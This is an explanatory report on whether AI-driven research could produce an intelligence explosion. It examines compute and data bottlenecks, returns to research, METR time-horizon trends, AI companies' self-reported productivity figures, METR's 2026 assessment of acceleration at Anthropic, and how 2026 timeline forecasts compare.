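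Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that software progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve r and "could very plausibly block" an intelligence explosion. Using Forethought's earlier estimate that efficiency doubles every 13 months at a fixed budget similarly lowers r in the calculation for OpenAI, from 0.96 to 0.56.

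Researchers look for algorithms that suit the compute they expect to have, which is the best reason to think software gains would continue if compute stopped growing. Developers expected more compute each year, so they had good reason to prefer designs that do well in large runs. If their compute were fixed, they would look for algorithms that make better use of it. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms there are. Epoch AI's Ho thinks they are probably hard to find, because otherwise researchers would already have found them. He now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before studying scale dependence, but he still gives about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year.

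### Dividing research among many workers

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual models ignore limits on how much research can be done in parallel. They allow progress to be arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once. But unlike a second factory, a second research team adds nothing if it only repeats the first team's discovery. Many experiments also consist of steps that must follow one another, and a million AI researchers would have to divide up the work, avoid duplicating it and learn from one another's results.

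Trammell therefore adds another factor, the technology for working in parallel. Examples include accurate simulators and Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. If this technology improves at least as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, r determines whether progress accelerates, as usual. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it keep accelerating.

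AI systems that do research have some advantages over human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI takes over research. The systems may also become smarter, which doesn't require dividing the work any further. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell thinks an Einstein and a Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

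Trammell doesn't estimate how quickly parallel working improves, so his argument is more a reason to distrust predictions of an explosion within months of automation than evidence that it wouldn't happen at all.

### Data

Forethought also examines whether a shortage of data would stop the feedback. It expects the amount of data to be a minor problem, because software progress includes learning more from the same data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. It considers data quality a more serious problem. Companies currently improve training data by filtering text and paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist.

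New methods would also lack the mass of human writing that explains today's methods. Current models have learned a lot about Transformers partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI invented a replacement, later models would have little to learn from, and a few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough while models still need many examples of each idea.

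Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it. If every doubling takes 50% longer, the first three doublings in the example where r is 2 take 18, 12.7 and 9 months instead of 12, 8.5 and 6, so each is still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

This reasoning holds only if the extra difficulty stays the same from one doubling to the next. Better data accounted for about two thirds of the gain in the experiment with recipes and text collections. If those gains stopped once data reached human quality, r would fall to a third of its measured value, and each doubling could take longer than the last. Forethought expects AI to keep improving data by using reinforcement learning and thinking longer about each example. Reinforcement learning has already produced better data than people can,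 but it is unclear how far this extends beyond tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### Whether the feedback is already self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating today without any growth in compute or human staff. In their model, it would if this product were greater than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency

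They set the first term, r, to 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 7 points must also triple research effort, which means each point must raise effort by about 15%.

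They estimate that productivity has actually risen by about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. The estimate therefore assumes that productivity rose from 1× to 4× over those 16 points. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise to about 12×.

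The result depends on the assumed rate of software progress. If efficiency grows 10× a year while research inputs triple, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But that estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain, and human work is only part of research. If human work accounts for a third of research, making people four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

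The average may also not show a recent increase, since newer models help researchers much more than early ones did. AI may speed up only some kinds of research. If two necessary parts of training each take half of the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by only about half. Progress would then slow unless AI could improve the other part too, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

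In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (METR, 2026), two co-authors who work at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, describe the calculation as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. It also shows that progress can be rapid for other reasons, so fast progress alone wouldn't show that feedback had become self-amplifying.

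METR has also tested AI agents on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models a well-optimised version and up to $10,000 each. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but so far reaches only the low ones. The test covers one small problem, and METR ran it before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

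### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI helps their research. Most of the figures below appear in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, and Willison (2026) reproduces OpenAI's chart of spending per researcher. Epoch AI made the only outside measurement.

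| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from Claude, as estimated by Anthropic's staff | About 4× | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8× higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024 | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes | 80%, up from under 5% before the preview of Claude Code | Anthropic (self-reported) |
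| How often Claude makes better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI for internal coding | Rose 100-fold in six months | OpenAI (self-reported, July 2026) |
| Daily spending on coding agents by the median OpenAI researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI (self-reported) |
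| Days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code | About 8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier | Epoch AI |

These figures are good evidence that researchers use AI much more than before, but weaker evidence that research is faster. Spending on agents is a cost, and an engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that produced short snippets to agents that write entire files, which would increase the amount of code even if its value grew less. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated smaller gains, of 1.4× to 2×.

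A faster rate of improvement in software efficiency would be better evidence, but estimates of that rate are so uncertain that even a doubling could go unnoticed.

### Experiments that would test the bottlenecks

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should now run experiments. They want to know how much software progress comes from data, which the 2026 experiment with recipes and text collections began to measure in small models. They also suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they invent. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a team with a tenth of another team's compute should have about 22% of its effective research effort, or about 40% if the weight is 0.4.

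Such a trial would be expensive with human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. This would show when extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination delays that point.

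Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that do well in small training runs still do well in large ones. If they usually do, fixed compute would limit software progress less. But testing this at the largest scale would take as much compute as training a leading model, which very few organisations can afford. A reader of their post doubts that new experiments would reveal much that ordinary machine-learning research hasn't. The reader would rather track whether AI is overcoming specific obstacles to automating research, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty learning continuously on the job.

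## What the trends imply for forecasts of AI capability

To predict when AI will be able to do a job, forecasters usually estimate how fast effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) will grow and how much of it the job requires. They have fairly good data on training compute, poorer data on software efficiency, and very little on how much effective compute a job requires.

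### The biological anchors forecast of 2020

Few language models did useful work in 2020, so forecasters had little to extrapolate from. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used the brain as a guide instead. It estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI notes that the method treats compute as a key bottleneck, which lets forecasters work with a measurable quantity.

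Cotra started from the amount of computation the brain performs, which Carlsmith had estimated. A network that matched the brain would still need training, and the amount depends on how long it must act before its performance can be judged. A word prediction can be checked at once, while a single attempt at running a company could take years. Cotra therefore considered several hypotheses about the computation needed for training, ranging from what one brain performs between birth and adulthood to what all the brains in evolutionary history performed. She gave these hypotheses a combined probability of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

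The smallest of these anchors, used alone, set the compute requirement for transformative AI too low. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years. Training Chinchilla took about that much compute, and training Grok 4 took about 800 times as much, but neither model was transformative in Cotra's sense.

Cotra then projected what the largest buyer could afford:

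affordable effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

She assumed that each factor would grow steadily and eventually level off.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Equivalent growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Halves about every 2.5 years | 1.3× | 1.3× to 1.5× |
| Spending on the largest training run | About $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years | 1.4× after 2025 | About 3.5× |
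| Compute needed for a given result | Halves every two to three years | 1.3× to 1.4× | About 3×, with high uncertainty |

The inputs are separate, so other people can test them one at a time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* does this by comparing them with predictions from a forecasting tournament.

Hardware has improved about as fast as Cotra assumed, or slightly faster, while spending has grown and software has improved much faster than she assumed. For software, she started from Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed for image classification halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because researchers had worked directly on reducing the compute needed for that test and would probably make slower progress elsewhere. Most measurements of language models have instead suggested shorter halving times. But if Whitfill's criticism is right and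 the true rate of software progress is near 1.1× a year, even her cautious estimate was too high.

Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply to growth of about 2.5× a year in effective compute. At 15× a year, effective compute grows as much in one year as it would in three years at her rates. Her median date for affordable transformative AI was 2052, within a range of 2036 to 2100. Faster growth in spending and faster progress in software are a large part of why many forecasters now expect it much sooner.

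### How a compute slowdown would affect task horizons

Newer forecasts often use METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do month-long tasks depend heavily on how quickly its time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, doubles. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month's work. Kwa and colleagues calculated that at 218 days per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. At four months per doubling, it would take only 2.7 years. They expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

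Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the size of that slowdown. Their model reduces to this formula:

horizon growth = γ × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

Growth here means the yearly change in the natural logarithm, so 5× a year counts as 1.61. γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. It is estimated at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 10^0.454, or about 2.8, times as long. r is again the return to research, and the rate of software progress is r times the growth in experimental compute. In this model, better software comes from experiments, which need chips. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth of the horizon.

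The formula requires γ to stay constant as models grow. The team checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes several sizes of model built with nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after the team adjusted for how each model divided its compute between model size and training text. But the check covers only two families, most of the horizons came from benchmark scores instead of METR's tasks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

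The team then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays would be longer, and even the week-long milestone would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

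Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. The model assumes that AI systems doing research cannot make up for a shortage of chips, so its forecasts hold only until they do.

### Effective compute under different assumptions

If spending slows to match companies' cash flow, purchases of new compute might grow somewhat less than 2× a year. The table uses 2× for training compute after a slowdown. It converts each tripling of effective compute into 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Cunningham and colleagues do. It also converts effective compute into horizon doubling times, using γ = 0.454.

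| Scenario | Compute per year | Software per year | Effective compute per year | Index points per year | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue | 5× | 3× | 15× | 17 | 6.8 months |
| Compute slows, software doesn't | 2× | 3× | 6× | 11 | 10 months |
| Compute slows, software slows in proportion | 2× | 1.6× | 3.2× | 7 | 16 months |
| Compute slows, but AI doubles the pace of software | 2× | 9× | 18× | 18 | 6.3 months |

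The 1.6× figure is based on the assumption that software progress keeps its past ratio to compute growth. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 2× a year is 0.30/0.70, or 43%, as fast as growth of 5×. Software progress would therefore slow from 3× a year to 3^0.43, or about 1.6×, and effective compute would grow 2 × 1.6 = 3.2× a year. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 340-fold if software slowed with compute, about 7,800-fold if software kept its pace, and about 760,000-fold if both past trends continued.

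The choice between 6× and 3.2× depends on whether software gains need growing compute, either because researchers must run larger experiments or because the best designs help only in larger training runs. Whitfill and colleagues assume that they do. Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky. The last row shows that if automation overcame this bottleneck and doubled the pace of software progress, the gain would more than make up for the whole compute slowdown.

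The first row's doubling time of 6.8 months is close to METR's historical figure of seven months, but this is weak confirmation. Whitfill and colleagues used the same relationship in reverse to estimate software progress from the horizon trend, and got 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9× to 37×.

### What neuromorphic chips would add

The value of a more efficient chip can be expressed as the time that ordinary growth would take to deliver the same increase in compute:

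years gained = log(energy saving)/log(yearly growth in compute)

If power were the only limit, a tenfold saving in power would allow ten times as much compute. With compute growing 5× a year, that equals about 1.4 years of growth, and a hundredfold saving equals about 2.9 years. If compute were growing only 2× a year, the same savings would equal more years of growth.

| What limits training | Tenfold energy saving | Hundredfold energy saving |
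|---|---|---|
| Power, with compute growing 5× a year | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Power, with compute growing 2× a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Power, but the new chips can only run finished models | 5 months | 5 months |
| Money | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |

The first two rows assume that the saving applies to training, which nobody has shown for a large language model on neuromorphic hardware. The third row assumes that a developer uses half of its power to serve users, roughly OpenAI's split of compute in 2025. A tenfold saving on serving would free 45% of the total power, which would let the developer run 1.9 times as much training if it could get more conventional chips. A larger saving would add little because serving would already use only 5% of the total power.

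The last row uses the earlier figures for the cost of Colossus and its electricity. If the new chips cost the same as the old ones, a tenfold energy saving would let a developer with a fixed budget buy only about 11% more compute.

All these figures also hold only if chips and data don't run out first. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run with ten times the compute needs more than three times as much text.

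A more efficient chip also raises compute only once, after which growth continues at whatever rate the other limits allow. Its advantage over conventional chips shrinks while engineers bring it to market. Rahman found that conventional chips improve 1.4× a year. At that rate, a tenfold lead would fall to 2.6-fold in four years unless the new design improved too. If compute grows 5× a year, the remaining lead would equal about seven months of growth.

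### From effective compute to capability

A scaling law predicts how much a model's error on text will fall, but no known formula connects that error to the ability to do a job. Forecasters try to make up for this with test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number, which is useful for comparing models, but forecasters still have to guess the score at which AI could replace a researcher.

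Time horizons are easier to interpret because they are in hours of human work, but they depend greatly on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, AI's horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and a third to half as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. An agent with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and three to five hours on the companies' tasks. At four months per doubling, going from the shorter horizon to the longer one would take nearly two years.

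METR updated its measurements in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

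Reinforcement learning works well on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as passing a programming test. It is much harder to apply where success takes months to confirm, and choosing a research direction is closer to this kind of task.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at actual research tasks. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models.

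Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He finds that the length of real-world tasks OpenAI's models can complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Success on longer tasks still rose quickly, and the two trends are compatible because reliable performance may lag behind occasional success. An agent that succeeds a third of the time can save a researcher a lot of work if failures are easy to spot, but it can't work unsupervised.

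### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after spending 11 weeks examining the company's data, including results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, a year of this progress would have taken about two years.

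METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR is right about compute, software progress must have sped up by much more than 1.9 times. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew 5× a year throughout and the past relationship between effective compute and the index still held. An old pace of 15× a year in effective compute would then have become 15^1.9, or about 170× a year. Dividing by the 5× growth in training compute leaves about 34× a year for software, compared with 3× before.

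A jump that large is a reason to doubt that the relationship still holds. Training on tasks that resemble the tests could raise the index without improving performance on other work as much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. It gave 1.3 to 3 times as a plausible range for the overall acceleration.

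The result depends on the choice of models and tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

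### Why forecasts made in 2026 disagree

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, changed its forecasts several times in 2026. Its model uses effective compute, as Cotra's did, but it includes AI's ability to speed up the research that improves software. The group says trends in staff and compute also change the growth rate.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) focused on an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought METR's horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one.

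By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) had become less satisfied with horizons as a guide, because nobody knows which horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, they subtract 1 from the speedup and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals, so a speedup of 1.5× would become 2×, then 3×, then 5×. This measures usefulness more directly, but the estimates come partly from employees, who may overstate their gains.

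METR's study then changed the forecast sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. This figure follows if the pace is 1.9 times its old level and AI caused 80% of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of reaching this speedup by November was less than 4%.

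All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The group's simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7× estimate, the full model's median date was February 2027. That date deserves less weight than the simpler results. The model had given such an acceleration a very low probability, so the remaining simulations have unusual settings, and the group does not yet know why the model was wrong. The date also moves later when they require the simulations to match a 1.2× speedup in May.

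Forecasts depend as much on whether the acceleration compounds as on its present size. If progress stays at twice its old pace, the next two years will bring as much progress as four years at the old pace, but if it starts at twice the old pace and the pace doubles every year, they will bring almost nine years' worth. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, whereas her 2020 model had a median of 2052.

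Others read the same evidence more cautiously. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, partly because small differences in acceleration can move the date a great deal. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the consensus, even among the people most worried about AI, is that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

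| Forecast | What it predicts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | Month-long software tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 | Software progress needs more compute, and compute growth slows |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Horizons keep growing quickly, and a one-year horizon is enough |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | AI already speeds up research substantially and will do so more |
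| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% for the same milestone in 2027 | The acceleration is real, but its future course is uncertain |

These milestones differ, so the dates are not directly comparable. A system with a one-month horizon could still lack the judgment to replace a research team. But the largest disagreement is about what drives progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute would also slow software progress, while the AI Futures Project expects AI labour to make up for much of the shortage.

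METR's finding supports the AI Futures Project's view on this point, since Anthropic seems to have sped up without faster growth in training compute. The finding doesn't refute the compute-based model, because experiments also use compute, and a company can speed up software progress by using more chips for them. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.
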